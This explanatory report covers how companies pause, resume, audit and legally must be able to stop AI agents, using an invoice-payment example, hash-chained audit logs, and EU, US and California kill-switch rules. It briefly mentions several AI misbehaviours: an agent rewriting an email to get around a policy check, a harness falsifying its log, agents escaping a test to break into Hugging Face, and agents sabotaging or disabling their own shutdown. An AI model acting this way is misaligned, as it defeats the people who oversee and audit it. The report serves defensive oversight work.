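Every method in the comparison delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques also stopped every bad email but needed 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much the results depend on the person who labels the tools.

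Atomix also helped agents finish their work when tools failed, about as much as restoring a checkpoint did. On simulated customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, agents completed 17 of 30 cleanly with Atomix and 16 with restored checkpoints. They completed at most two with any of the other methods or with no protection. The prototype runs as a single process, so a company with programs on several machines couldn't use it as it is. It also can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. For example, a bank might accept a transfer just before the email to the supplier fails.

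### Requests already on their way

Stopping the agent prevents its next step but doesn't cancel a request the bank already has. Canceling that request requires sending the bank a new one, which may arrive too late. A request may also be waiting in one of the company's own queues, and another program will still send it unless the steward stops that queue too.

Before the agent resumes, the company should sort the agent's payments into those never sent, those the bank has confirmed and those still without an answer. The agent can send the unsent ones and skip the confirmed ones, but someone has to ask the bank about the rest.

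Approvals can't be rewound either. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. Then it returns to the checkpoint to compare another supplier. Its restored files show neither the approval nor the payment, so it might ask for approval again or buy a second laptop.

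The paper proposes keeping a record that the agent can't edit and checking it before allowing a restore. The restored request for approval then reuses the original approval, and a plan that would pay both suppliers fails the check. Besides listing past calls and approvals, the record has to link each call to its purchase, because a restored "approve purchase" call looks the same whether or not it needs a new approval. The paper supports the method with machine-checked proofs and 19 small tests, but includes no trial in a working business.

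### What to check before the agent continues

A correctly restored agent may still act on old information. LangChain advises developers to have the agent reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before it changes anything. Rereading is especially important with durable execution, because replay returns the saved result of a lookup. If the agent read the supplier's account number on Monday and resumes on Thursday, it will get Monday's number unless the developer adds a fresh lookup.

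For each held invoice, the program should check the following just before it pays:

- **Payment:** Has a clerk already paid the invoice by hand, or has the supplier cancelled it?
- **Account:** Does the account number still match the supplier register?
- **Amount:** Has a discount expired or a credit note arrived?
- **Permissions:** Is the agent still allowed to use the payment tool, and are its credentials valid?
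- **Approval:** Does the approval cover this amount and account, and is it unused?
- **Rules:** Does the payment comply with the rules now in force?

These checks can affect one another. Suppose A-2291 offers 2% off for payment by Wednesday, and the steward approves €8,232. If the agent resumes on Thursday, the company owes €8,400. Her approval doesn't cover that amount, so the program has to request approval again. LangChain also says the program should look up the approval in the company's records, because the signal that restarts the agent shows only that someone has come back.

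Checking again can also remove a protection. The €8,400 payment went to the steward because its account had been on file for only 12 days, and the rule covers accounts up to 30 days old. If the payment waits three weeks, the account will be 33 days old and a new check will allow the payment, even though nobody has phoned the supplier. New checks should therefore be able to add holds, but only a steward's decision should remove one.

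## Keeping a record that an auditor can check

Suppose the steward phones the supplier about invoice A-2291 and approves the €8,400 payment, and the agent resumes and pays. Three months later, the supplier complains that the money never arrived. An auditor has to establish who requested the payment, which rule applied, what the steward approved and what the bank did. The steward has handled about 1,500 requests since then and doesn't remember this one. The dashboard's traces may have been deleted, since some products keep them for only 30 days. The auditor needs a lasting record that the company made when the payment was requested, approved and sent.

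### The record for invoice A-2291

| Entry | Time | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42:07 | Gateway | Agent `accounts-payable` 3.2, owned by the head of accounts payable, requests `pay_supplier`: invoice A-2291, €8,400, supplier S0417, account ending 3071 |
| 2 | 10:42:07 | Policy engine | Evidence: account on file for 12 days, injection score 0.08. Rule version 7c41. Verdict: escalate |
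| 3 | 10:42:08 | Workflow system | Invoice paused, checkpoint 118 saved |
| 4 | 11:15:40 | Approval application | Steward M. Okafor approves €8,400 to the account ending 3071. Reason: "Phoned the number on file. J. Lind confirmed the new account" |
| 5 | 11:15:41 | Workflow system | Invoice resumed from checkpoint 118 |
| 6 | 11:15:42 | Gateway | Approval matches the amount and account and is unused. Rule version still 7c41. Request sent with key `S0417-A2291-1` |
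| 7 | 11:15:44 | Bank | €8,400 sent to the account ending 3071, with the bank's reference number |

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a similar set of fields. Their record lists the proposed action, the action that ran and its effect separately, so an auditor can see if the agent requested €8,400 but the program sent €84,000. It also includes the versions of the agent's program and tools, and any agent that delegated the task. They leave out the model's reasoning because it raises privacy concerns and some providers may forbid logging it. An auditor loses little, since the agent's own explanation is weak evidence.

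*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the company logs. If entry 2 omitted the account's age, nobody could tell whether the 30-day rule had required an approval. The record should also include refused attempts. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. Without a record of the first attempt, the auditor can't tell whether the agent was getting around the rule.

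The "written by" column matters because an agent that logs its own approvals could log one that nobody gave. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, and the mail gateway shows that the email was sent. But the firm's policy requires approval from a separate authorization server, which has no record of one. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim.

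Zhao and colleagues recommend settling four things before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and their writers, and how to reach a verdict. For example, the claim "a steward approves every risky payment" might become "in March, a steward approved every payment that rule version 7c41 escalated, before the bank received it". One exception contradicts this claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the records include every payment. If a storage failure destroyed an hour of approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the payments from that hour complied, and should report the lost records rather than a violation. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested the method.

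### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

After the complaint, someone with access to the database could rewrite entry 4 to name a different steward. A hash chain lets an auditor detect such a change.

A hash function, `H`, turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, changing one letter produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a chain, each hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

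`hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)`

Here `rᵢ` is the i-th record, `hᵢ₋₁` is the previous hash, and `||` means concatenation. Each hash therefore depends on all earlier records.

For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous hash by 31, add the payment in euros, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. If the starting hash is 0 and the first payment is €2,350, the first hash is 356. If the second payment is €8,400, the second hash is the remainder when 356 × 31 + 8,400 is divided by 997, which is 493.

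| Record | Payment | Original hash | Hash if someone changes €8,400 to €4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2,350 | 356 | 356 |
| 2 | €8,400 | 493 | 881 |
| 3 | €610 | 938 | 5 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 881 for the second record, but the stored hash is 493. If the culprit also replaces 493 with 881, the third hash no longer matches. To hide the change, the culprit has to recalculate every later hash, which takes a computer very little time. But the last hash then changes from 938 to 5, and an auditor who kept a copy of the original will notice.

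Without that copy, the auditor cannot detect tampering by someone who controls the whole database. The culprit can also delete the third record, because the remaining two still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues changed or deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed every change and deletion except those at the last record. Adding a stored summary of every 100 records exposed those too. But only comparison with hashes kept outside the system exposed a complete second version of the log with its own valid chain.

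The company could email the latest hash to its outside auditor every hour, so that only records added since the last email could be altered undetected. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 records on a cheap network, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. They consider it worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. For internal audits, they recommend keeping a chain in storage that nobody can overwrite.

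AWS offers something similar in CloudTrail, its log of activity in a customer's cloud account. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the service produces an hourly file with a hash of each log file, signs it and includes the previous file's signature. Someone still has to run the validation, because turning the feature on only produces these files. AWS delivers them to the same storage area as the logs, in a separate folder, so the company should restrict who can delete them.

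### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain protects records only after they are added to it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the program that runs a coding agent falsify its own log. In 14 runs the program left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified all 28 logs.

Records can also go missing without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, lost tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several calls at once, or one with an invalid argument, the program rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection, so the log showed no sign of a gap.

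The researchers found these gaps because a separate program kept its own ledger of the messages to and from the model. Comparing the ledger with the agent's log reveals entries that were left out of the log or made up. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. When given only the log, two of the three AI models tested noticed about half of the alterations, while the third noticed 85% but also flagged 42% of unaltered logs. A human panel that also had only the log, deciding by majority, noticed 37%.

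The bank statement can serve as the second record for payments, as in the company's evening comparison. For edits to the supplier register, the company could use the register database's own log. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

### Replaying the verdict

The auditor can test entry 2 by running the decision again. She loads version 7c41 of the rules, enters €8,400 and 12 days, and should get "escalate". Any other result means the record is wrong or the engine didn't apply the rule correctly. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes what OPA can store for each decision, including the input, verdict, time and rule version.

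The auditor has to use the stored inputs. The account is now over 100 days old, so if she takes its age from today's register, the rule returns "allow". Today's rules might also give a different answer. She has to take the injection score from the record too, because a second scoring might differ.

OPA can save the results of calls to outside services for this purpose, but it drops those results if the record becomes too large to upload. It also drops whole records if decisions exceed a rate limit the company set. The auditor should therefore check that the number of stored decisions matches the number of requests at the gateway.

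The same method doesn't work for the model, which may produce a different request from the same invoice. Running the agent again can't prove what it originally requested in March, so the company has to keep that request. Replay shows that the engine correctly sent the request to a steward, but not why the agent made it.

The agent may also have acted on an old rule still in its memory. *From Agentic Harness to Evidence Harness*, a user's post on the European Commission discussion site Futurium, describes a company whose agent keeps using a €50,000 threshold for human review after the company lowers it to €20,000. To explain why a €30,000 case went ahead without review, an auditor needs to know both the threshold in force and the one the agent had.

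### VeriWeave Govern

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a research system, released in September 2026, that combines replay with checks on the evidence behind each action. The system scores each document an agent submits on the authority of its source, whether it is current and signed, what it contains, and whether it contradicts other evidence. It accepts only documents whose scores reach a threshold, and each rule lists the types of document it requires. For example, if the rule for a changed bank account required a signed call note, ten forwarded emails couldn't replace the note.

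The verdict then follows a fixed order:

1. If any matching rule prohibits the action, the verdict is "deny".
2. If a rule requires review, required evidence is missing or no rule matches, the verdict is "review".
3. Otherwise, the verdict is "allow".

The system stores in a hash chain the matching rules, its assessment of each document, the reasons for the verdict and a hash of the rule set. An auditor can therefore replay a decision under the rules that applied at the time. Running the old inputs through the current software would test the software rather than the original decision.

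They tested the system on 60,000 artificial cases, including forged signatures, outdated documents and unknown actions. It reached the correct verdict in 98.9% of cases and never allowed an action it should have stopped. Two conventional access-control methods scored 58.6% and 49.5%, but they had no way to assess evidence, and the answer key used the same logic as VeriWeave. Removing one control at a time is more informative:

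| Control removed | Correct verdicts | Cases wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 0% |
| Evidence requirements | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| Priority of "deny" over other verdicts | 76.8% | 21.2% |
| Review of unknown actions | 86.0% | 12.8% |
| Human review | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Use of the rules in force at the time | 91.6% | 6.7% |
| Check for contradictions | 98.8% | 0.1% |

The team also wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and had two people label them independently. VeriWeave agreed with them on 80%. It allowed nothing they would have stopped, but it sent a reviewer 30 of the 80 actions they would have allowed. If it sent the company's ordinary invoices to review at the same rate, the steward would receive about 150 of 400 each day.

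OPA and Cedar, running equivalent rules, also scored 80% and erred only in this direction. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 97.3% and also never wrongly allowed an action. The team's provisional labels from development differed from the human labels on 30 cases, again because they called for review where both people said "allow". So the result probably depends more on how cautious the rules were than on the software. The two people agreed on all 150 cases, which suggests the scenarios were clearer than many real ones.

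The system answered 40,040 requests without a failure. The researchers confirmed that its hash chain was valid after an ordinary test run, but they don't report trying to tamper with the chain or testing the system with working auditors.

### Auditing while the agents work

An auditor can work from a read-only copy of the records without stopping the agents. Her searches can't slow down the payment checks, and her login can't change an entry. The copy will be slightly out of date because tools such as OPA upload their records in batches.

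She can run some tests automatically on all 8,000 payments a month:

- Does each payment on the bank statement have a request and a verdict?
- Does each escalated payment have an earlier approval for the same amount and account?
- Did any approval release two payments?
- Does replaying each verdict give the stored answer?

These tests need separate fields for the amount, account and verdict. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched an ordinary text log for the policy check on a harmful action and got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search by field returned only the relevant entry.

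The payments to the fake supplier would pass all four tests. To find that kind of fault, the auditor has to open individual payments and ask for something like a delivery note. She can't do that for all 8,000, so she takes a random sample.

If a share `p` of payments is faulty, the chance that a sample of `n` contains at least one faulty payment is

`1 − (1 − p)ⁿ`

For a 95% chance with 1% faulty, `0.99ⁿ` has to be 0.05 or less, so `n` is ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or 298.1. She needs 299 payments. At five minutes each, that takes about 25 hours. The formula assumes that she recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only half, the effective share is `p ÷ 2`:

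| Faulty payments | Sample if she recognises every fault | Sample if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

A sample is good at finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 8 of the month's 8,000 payments are harmful, a sample of 299 has only about a 26% chance of including one. It would also include only about 18 of the 480 payments that went to a steward. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample from the escalated payments, and perhaps another from suppliers that joined the register in the past year. She should choose the payments after the month has ended and the company has sent her the latest hash, so that nobody can alter the chosen records before she checks them.

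### Storage, personal data and the approver's click

The records take little storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' records took 512 bytes each in simulated workloads, compared with 272 for a plain log entry. At seven entries for each of 400 invoices a day, the company would add less than 350 MB a year. Keeping all the text the model reads would add a few gigabytes. The delay is small too, at a median of 48 microseconds per record in their tests. Nian and colleagues measured 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action before it runs.

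Personal data is a harder problem. The record names the steward and the supplier's employee, and customer-service records may contain complaints about illness or debt. OPA can remove chosen fields before it uploads a record, and it lists the ones it removed. But removing a field can prevent replay. If the company removes the account's age, the auditor can no longer check the 30-day rule. The company could safely remove the supplier's phone number, which the rule doesn't use.

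Deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so Bindschaedler and colleagues chain only a hash of each record's contents and store the encrypted contents elsewhere. Each record has its own key, so the company can give an auditor the keys to three records out of a thousand without letting her open the rest. To erase a record, the company first re-encrypts any other records in the batch that it wants to keep. It then destroys the record's key and the batch key, which could be used to recreate it. The chain remains valid. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) likewise erases the encrypted contents and leaves the row in place.

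Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The time of each action and the name of the tool remain readable, and in a small department that may be enough to identify someone. The company also can't erase records it is legally required to keep.

Even a complete record can't show what the steward understood. Entry 4 proves that someone using Okafor's login approved €8,400 to a particular account, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, an approval doesn't reveal what the approver was thinking. In experiments, people often approved harmful requests even when the relevant facts were on the screen. The company can save exactly what the screen displayed and how long it was open, but 33 minutes could mean that the steward checked carefully or took a break.

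The stated reason is more useful if the auditor can check it. A reason like "Looks fine" gives an auditor nothing to investigate. Okafor wrote that she had phoned the number on file and spoken to J. Lind, so the auditor can look for that call in the phone system's log and ask Lind whether it took place.

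## Who may stop an agent, and what the law requires

The record for invoice A-2291 shows that Okafor approved the €8,400 payment. The auditor also has to check that the company had authorized her to approve it, and has to do the same for anyone who stops or restarts an agent. Gulf News advises businesses to decide who may stop an agent and who may approve its restart before an incident happens. Technical staff know how to disconnect a system, while business and risk teams know what the interruption would affect.

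### Dividing the authority

The company with the two agents could divide authority among five roles:

| Role | May do alone | May not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (the head of accounts payable) | Stop the agent for any reason | Restart it, or loosen its rules |
| On-call steward | Approve or reject held payments, withdraw a tool, pause the agent | Restore access, or stop the whole platform except in an emergency |
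| Rule author | Write and test rules | Put a rule into force |
| Auditor | Read every record | Change a rule, a record or an agent |
| Vendor of the model or platform | Stop its own service, on terms set in the contract | Change the company's rules or restart its agents |

The division follows an old accounting principle, separation of duties, under which no single person controls every step of a transaction. If Okafor could edit the rules as well as approve payments, she could raise the limit to €50,000, let a friend's invoice through and lower the limit again. An auditor who had written the rules would be checking her own work. A small department may have to give one person two roles, but it should at least separate payment approval from changes to the rules and the supplier register.

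Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. A mistaken ten-minute pause delays about eight payments, but a mistaken restart can send money to a fraudster. One steward can therefore pause the agent on suspicion alone. Before it restarts, somebody has to find the fault and deal with its effects.

The owner and the steward have different reasons to get a restart wrong. The owner answers for late payments and may want the agent back too soon. The steward answers for fraud and may keep it off too long. The company can require both to agree, and can write that requirement as code too, here in Rego:

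```rego
default allow_restart := false

allow_restart if {
  input.owner_approval.person in data.owners
  input.steward_approval.person in data.stewards
  input.owner_approval.person != input.steward_approval.person
}
```

The last condition matters when one person holds both roles. If either approval is missing, the agent stays off.

Stopping the whole platform cuts off every customer, so requiring two people to agree to it is reasonable too, but this can delay the stop if one of them is asleep. Suppose each steward answers a call within ten minutes 90% of the time, independently of the others. If either of two stewards can order the stop, the chance of getting the order within ten minutes is 99%. If both must agree, it falls to 81%. Adding a third steward and requiring any two to agree raises it to about 97%.

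An emergency power closes most of the remaining gap by letting one steward stop the platform at once. A second person then has 30 minutes to confirm the stop or narrow it. If nobody answers, the stop should stay in place while the request goes to a senior manager, because letting it lapse would restart the agents without anyone's approval. The auditor reviews the decision afterwards. The company shouldn't punish a steward for an honest false alarm, because that would make other stewards hesitate to stop the platform.

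### The EU's duties, and when they begin

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight and logging only for high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. The rest are used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits and critical infrastructure. Paying invoices isn't on the list, so these duties most likely don't apply to the accounts-payable agent. They would normally apply if the same company used an agent to rank job applicants.

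The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee and interrupt it (Article 14) | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so (Article 26) |
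| Logging | Make the system record events automatically (Article 12) | Not responsible for the design |
| Keeping logs | At least six months for logs it controls (Article 19) | At least six months for logs it controls (Article 26) |
| When the system may present a risk | Investigate and correct, disable or withdraw it as needed (Article 20) | Suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities (Article 26) |

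Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to override the system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. The Act applies these requirements as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. For the hiring agent, it might mean that no rejection letters go out while half the applications are still unscored. The article also doesn't require that other agents keep running or that the work can resume. Those are business requirements, so a crude switch that stops everything could comply with the law if it leaves the system in a safe state.

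When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. This is the article's only two-person rule, and it does not cover stopping a system.

The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may change the six-month minimum. A deployer that relied on dashboard traces kept for only 30 days would have to export them to longer-term storage.

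These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Vendors who claim that EU law already requires companies to have a halt function are therefore wrong, and even once the duties apply, they won't cover every agent.

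### The bills in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) is a House bill aimed mainly at model developers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse.

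The bill covers an AI system only if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The invoice company meets none of these conditions, but a large software firm that sells a product built on someone else's model might meet them all.

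The Department of Homeland Security would have to require covered companies to maintain four abilities:

- to stop the model from processing requests
- to end users' access
- to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- to shut the system down

The third is a targeted stop. The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists slowing the model and disabling capabilities as abilities companies would have to maintain, but the bill only requires the department to consider mandating them.

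After a covered incident, the department could order a proportionate response. According to Anadolu Agency, the company would carry out the order, and officials would have no way to do so themselves. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

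The bill covers sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but only when these happen outside structured testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from a test and used an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered that incident, even though it drew so much attention to the bill. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, since the bill defines red-teaming (adversarial testing) as taking place in one. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define.

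A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department has five days to answer. The order stays in force during this time, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the first ruling. If the invoice company's agent depended on that model, about 2,000 invoices would pile up. The bill gives such customers no right to petition the department and has no separate procedure for lifting an order once the danger is over.

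The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Republican senator John Kennedy, sounds broader. He described it as requiring a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, and it would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The objection blocked the fast track, but the Senate didn't vote the bill down.

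### California's proposal

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down fully. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that told officials to consult experts and recommend changes to state law within two months. The order does not require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). One option was a shutoff that an independent organisation would keep testing, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

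The resulting report recommends that developers prove they can shut down their models, and that the state be able to order a shutdown itself. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the state's power as a response to companies that refuse to contain a system. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) adds that the report envisages several layers of intervention rather than a simple on-off switch. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives more of the procedure, which resembles an emergency power with later review:

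| | House bill | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| When officials may act | After they determine that a covered incident has occurred | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| How far they may go | A proportionate response | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| Challenge | Petition to the department, then a federal appeals court | Court review, with a possible temporary injunction |
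| Ending the order | No separate procedure | Officials lift it once the imminent danger has passed |
| Review afterwards | Check on compliance and a report to Congress | Investigation and updated safety guidance |

California's version handles restarting better. It also lets officials act before harm occurs, which makes false alarms more likely and the court's role more important.

None of this is law. On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order the following week to help agencies prepare for bills that lawmakers had drafted, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "real shutdown authority". Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, told CapRadio that he expected lawmakers to take up AI no earlier than January, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative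 session for wildfire liability* (2026).

Congress could still limit what California may do. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar new state duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting if passed as introduced. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but hasn't published the text.

### Guidance for organisations that use agents

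The American measures would affect the invoice company mostly through a possible outage. Singapore and Australia have published guidance on the agents an organisation runs itself.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is guidance for any organisation that deploys agents, including agents bought from a vendor. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It distinguishes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to only observing. In between, a person might approve every payment, or only payments above a set amount, such as the finance department's €10,000 limit.

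IMDA also recommends rolling agents out gradually, monitoring them continuously and auditing the people who oversee them. Its measures include how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they answer. A steward who approves each payment in three seconds probably isn't reading the requests.

The Australian Government wrote its agentic AI addendum for its own agencies, extending an existing technical standard. The addendum separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. Agencies must set minimum technical requirements for kill switches and map each switch to an operational control. They must also design auditable fail-safes, such as automatic rollback. The "should" criteria include escalation and human review at each decision point, and approvals for high-impact tools.

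That wording is stronger on the ability to intervene, whereas IMDA gives more attention to when a person should approve an action. For the invoice company, the approval checkpoint protects more money, because a kill switch cannot recall a transfer. Australia's addendum goes further on what happens after a stop, recommending that agencies be able to restore the last known safe state and decommission agents securely so that no access remains. Its monitoring covers changes in an agent's constraints and authorisations as well as its behaviour, which would catch an agent that kept its payment tool after the finance department had withdrawn it.

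### Should the law require a kill switch?

Supporters argue that a company can't improvise a shutdown during an emergency. Lawyer Parag Amin, quoted in Newsweek, compares a required kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to systems that can cause catastrophic harm. A developer also loses revenue for every hour its model is off, so it has a reason to delay a shutdown that others would want. California addresses this conflict of interest with the power to step in when a company refuses to act, while Kennedy's bill leaves the conflict in place.

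Opponents worry first about disrupting services that depend on the model. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the possibility that a shutdown would disrupt critical services. The House bill directs the department to consider that risk, along with backups, but an untested backup may not work. An agent tuned for one model can behave differently on an earlier one, and people can lose the skill to do the job themselves, which IMDA treats as a threat to business continuity. These risks are a good reason to require milder steps and tested fallbacks, but a weaker reason to have no switch, since without one a dangerous system would keep running in a real emergency.

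It is also unclear who should have the authority to stop an AI agent built into business software. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should decide. Both may need to, because the vendor can see an attack that affects all its customers, while only the customer knows that stopping the agent at 16:00 means missing payroll. A contract can let the vendor stop the agent first in defined emergencies and require it to notify the customer's steward at once.

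Paul objected to the breadth of the requirement, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds would exempt nearly all such software, though it could still stop working if it relied on a covered model that was shut down.

No single switch reaches every copy of a model, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which sells software for tracking agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. Gulf News notes that a provider's control over its own service doesn't extend to copies that others run. Anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights can keep using it after the developer shuts its own service down. The House bill directs the department to consider how companies release weights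 when it updates the definitions, but gives it no means of stopping downloaded copies. A legal duty can therefore work for hosted models, which many companies' agents use, but can do very little about the rest.

An agent might also disable its own switch. The House bill would make that a covered incident, but someone would have to notice it first. The regular independent tests that California proposes would at least show whether the switch works under realistic conditions.

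Rebholz recommends that companies control their own agents and defend against other people's. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests credentials that expire after a set time. The accounts-payable agent's access to the bank could expire at 17:00 every day. The agent would then stop even if no steward noticed a fault, and a person would have to let it start again in the morning.
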